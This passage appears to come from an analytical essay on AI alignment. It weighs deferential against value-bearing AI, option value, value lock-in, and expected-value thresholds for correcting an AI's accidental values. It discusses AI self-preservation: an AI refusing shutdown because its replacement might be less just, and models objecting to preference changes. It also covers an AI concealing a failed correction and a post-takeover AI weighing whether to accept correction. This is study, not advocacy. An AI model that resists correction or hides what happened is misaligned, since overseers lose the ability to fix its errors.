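Gloor also gives a reason to be wary of an AI that is easy to satisfy. A paperclip maximiser can turn every atom into paperclips, so anything it uses for other projects reduces the number of paperclips. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip has almost the whole universe left over for defence and research. That research could include detailed simulations of evolution, with many animals that suffer. Gloor would therefore steer away from such an AI, though he admits in a footnote that it may be easier to compromise with.

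Finnveden favours diminishing returns because they make compromise easier. The two traits aren't quite the same, but they have similar effects. Whether the bargaining advantage matters more than the danger from the AI's spare computers depends on whether the AI has anybody to bargain with. A modest appetite could prevent a war if the AI faces armed humans or powerful aliens. If it already rules alone, the bargaining advantage disappears but the danger remains.

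Gloor expected an AI modelled on the human brain to have more human-like values, and therefore a higher risk of a near miss. Language models may carry a similar risk because they learn from human writing, even though they aren't copies of brains. A fail-safe is therefore more important for an AI whose goals require people to exist than for one whose goal is to make paperclips.

### Whether good values make correction harder

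In an interview published by Robert Wiblin, a researcher called Max proposes training an AI whose only objective is to defer to human control. It would have no moral values, nor even a goal of harmlessness. Developers would reward it for actions such as shutting itself down or surrendering power. Max argues that any other goal would give the AI a motive to resist. An AI that valued justice, for instance, might refuse to be switched off because its replacement could be less just. On this view, even good values acquired by accident would be a hazard, because the better they were, the stronger the AI's case for preventing anyone from changing them.

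But a purely deferential AI would have no kindness to guide it if its deference failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the future is worth 1 if people keep control of the AI. They keep control of a purely deferential AI 90% of the time, and the future is worth 0 if they lose it. They keep control of an AI with decent values of its own only 80% of the time, but the future is worth 0.6 if they lose it. The future is then worth 0.9 on average with the deferential AI and 0.92 with the decent one. The deferential AI would be better if losing control of the decent one led to a future worth less than 0.5.

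An AI's motives may not have to resemble ours at all to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares an AI with alien motives to an image model. Altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the model, yet it may be reliable enough for practical use, and the AI might be reliable enough too. But the essay still presents it as alarming to rely on strange drives to make a superhuman AI turn down power over people, a kind of reliance that image models don't require.

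### Keeping the options open

Christiano concludes his post on good successors by arguing that even if we knew how to make an unaligned AI that would probably be good, we should strongly prefer an aligned AI because of its option value. With an aligned AI, people could study possible successors for as long as they liked and then hand over the future to one of them, whereas a handover today would be irreversible. He adds that people on both sides of this question can want worthwhile AI to fill the universe eventually, but they disagree about whether to settle for the kind we can build now.

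Suppose a successor has an 80% chance of creating a future worth 1 and a 20% chance of creating one worth 0. Handing over immediately has an expected value of 0.8. People with an aligned AI could first find out which kind of successor they had, then hand over to a good one or otherwise build their own future worth, say, 0.9. This option has an expected value of 0.98, and the extra 0.18 comes entirely from learning more before choosing.

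The argument is weaker if the people in charge would never use the option. If there is a 25% chance that they ignore the question and build a future of monuments worth 0.2, the aligned AI is worth about 0.79, slightly less than the immediate handover. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about whether powerful people would reflect are therefore a problem for Christiano too.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* makes a similar point about corrigible AI. It treats the human overseer and the obedient AI as a single agent, whose values may be a distorted version of the overseer's true ones. The overseer might give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, or have no interest in arguments against his moral beliefs. He might then never want to change course, even though his AI would let him do so at any time.

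Option value also matters less if nobody can build an aligned AI, or if waiting for one carries a high risk of extinction. Christiano suggests a good successor as a "Plan B" in case alignment turns out to be very hard. After a takeover, the AI holds the options, and people can hope to benefit from them only if it is willing to reconsider its own aims.

### Whether accidental values would last

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that has somehow acquired a wish for free people to get what they want. They mostly don't expect that wish to survive once the AI starts to reflect and modify itself. For example, an AI that loved puzzles and was slightly fond of people might conclude that it had liked people for the puzzles they set, and it could then build something that set better ones.

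There is also a strong argument that an AI would keep its values. A mother who loves her children wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if she would be happier afterwards, because she judges the pill by what she cares about now. An AI that was fond of people would have the same reason not to remove its fondness. Yudkowsky himself uses this reasoning to argue that an AI without a wish for novelty would never give itself one.

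Both views could be right about different stages. An AI with conflicting drives has no settled standard for rejecting changes, so it might lose some drives while it works out what it wants. After that, it would have a clear aim and the skill to protect it. Strong or useful drives seem most likely to survive the early stage. A slight fondness for people is neither strong nor useful, but it might survive because it interferes so little with the AI's other drives, which is roughly why Christiano expects some kindness to last.

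The result may also depend on how an AI stores its values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider AI systems whose goals are separate from the rest of their thinking, so that new knowledge doesn't change the goals. They contrast these with humans, who seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI systems are like humans in this way, new experiences could occasionally change what they value. Today's language models look closer to the human case, since nobody writes their goals down in one place.

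People don't always try to protect their values. They travel, go to university and have children, knowing that this may change what they care about. An AI that had acquired human curiosity might be equally willing to change. In tests, AI models sometimes object to having their preferences altered, but these tests mostly measure their written answers about hypothetical cases.

Even a small chance of losing a value adds up over many redesigns. If an AI's fondness for people has a 99% chance of surviving each redesign, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. At 99.99% per redesign, the chance rises to about 99%. An AI could make this loss less likely by keeping several records of its values and comparing them. With three records, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%.

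Backups don't protect an AI from bad reasoning, however. An AI that has permanently committed itself to happiness might find what looks like a proof that a new design of mind is twice as happy as the old one, and rebuild whole galaxies to the new design. If the proof contains a subtle mistake, the new minds might feel nothing, even though the AI's stated goal has not changed.

### Whether lasting would be good

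In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that what we do now could matter in the very distant future even if it neither causes nor prevents extinction. Many people doubt this and expect the effects of such actions to "wash out". His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists developments that could make early choices last extremely long, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of being, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways.

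MacAskill groups such mechanisms into those that increase control over the future and those that reduce disruption. A king who wanted his laws to last forever had to rely on his heirs, but an immortal ruler wouldn't need to, and a ruler who could design his subjects might not need to persuade them. MacAskill isn't very confident that these developments will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them well is very valuable. An AI takeover would bring several of them at once, since it would concentrate power in a ruler that doesn't age and can copy or redesign itself.

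If the AI's values are good, locking them in could prevent competition from displacing them. Suppose the AI's copies settle thousands of stars and compete for more. Copies that spend nothing on people could expand slightly faster, and after enough time they might hold most of the territory, even if nobody had ever decided that people didn't matter.

It would also preserve the AI's mistakes. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present flawed values could make our moral blind spots permanent. Its main concern is suffering, including the suffering that might follow if an uncontrolled AI had values that didn't prioritize preventing it. An AI that acquired human values by accident could easily have such values, because it would have learned from text in which people love their dogs but treat pigs as food.

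Lock-in is most attractive when values are likely to change for bad reasons, such as competition or copying errors, and least attractive when they might change because someone has found a good argument. But a bad argument can look like a good one. An AI could avoid being misled by refusing to think about anything that might change its values, but then it would never make moral progress.

The AI might instead lock in only a few values, a little like Germany's constitution, most of which can be amended by a two-thirds majority in both chambers, though no majority can remove its protection of human dignity. An AI could permanently rule out torture and remain open to argument about almost everything else. Someone, or the AI itself, would still have to decide what belonged on the permanent list. A list written in 1700 might have protected the property rights of slave owners, which is a good reason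 to keep the list short.

### When correction is worth the risk

Suppose developers find that an AI has acquired human-like values that nobody chose. It is still under their control, but may not be for much longer. Purely as an illustration, say that keeping the values would lead to a future worth 0.6, a successful correction to one worth 1, and a failed correction to one worth 0.1. If the correction succeeds with probability p, trying it is worth:

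p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p

This is more than 0.6 only if p is greater than 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. So the developers should leave these values alone if they think a correction is as likely to fail as to succeed, even though the values are far from ideal.

They could also let the values change on their own. If the values have a 50% chance of improving until the future is worth 0.9, and a 50% chance of deteriorating until it is worth 0.2, this option is worth 0.55, a little less than keeping them fixed. If the chance of improvement is 60%, it is worth 0.62, a little more than keeping them fixed.

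The 56% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Chance of success that correction needs |
|---|---|
| None | More than 56% |
| A failed correction leaves the AI as it was, worth 0.6 | Any chance above zero |
| A failed correction leads to a future worth −1 | More than 80% |
| The developers' own values are flawed, so success is worth only 0.7 | More than 83% |
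| The AI's present values have only a 30% chance of lasting, and the future is worth 0 if they don't | More than 9% |

The second row describes a laboratory that can restore an earlier version of its model, and such a laboratory might as well keep trying. That changes if the AI can resist correction or conceal what has happened. The developers might then believe a correction had worked when it had only taught the model to give better answers. The last row matters for anyone tempted to keep an AI's values because they seem decent, since leaving those values alone doesn't preserve much if they probably won't survive the AI's own reflection.

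An AI that has taken over can do this calculation itself. By its own standard, its present values may already lead to a future worth 1, in which case no correction could improve on them. It would have a reason to accept correction only if it also cared about being mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares think that, in practice, an AI's willingness to let people fix their own errors matters much more than whether its makers described human values exactly right. They also think this willingness would be hard to maintain as the AI became more capable, because an AI that accepts correction has to let people steer it away from what it currently wants.
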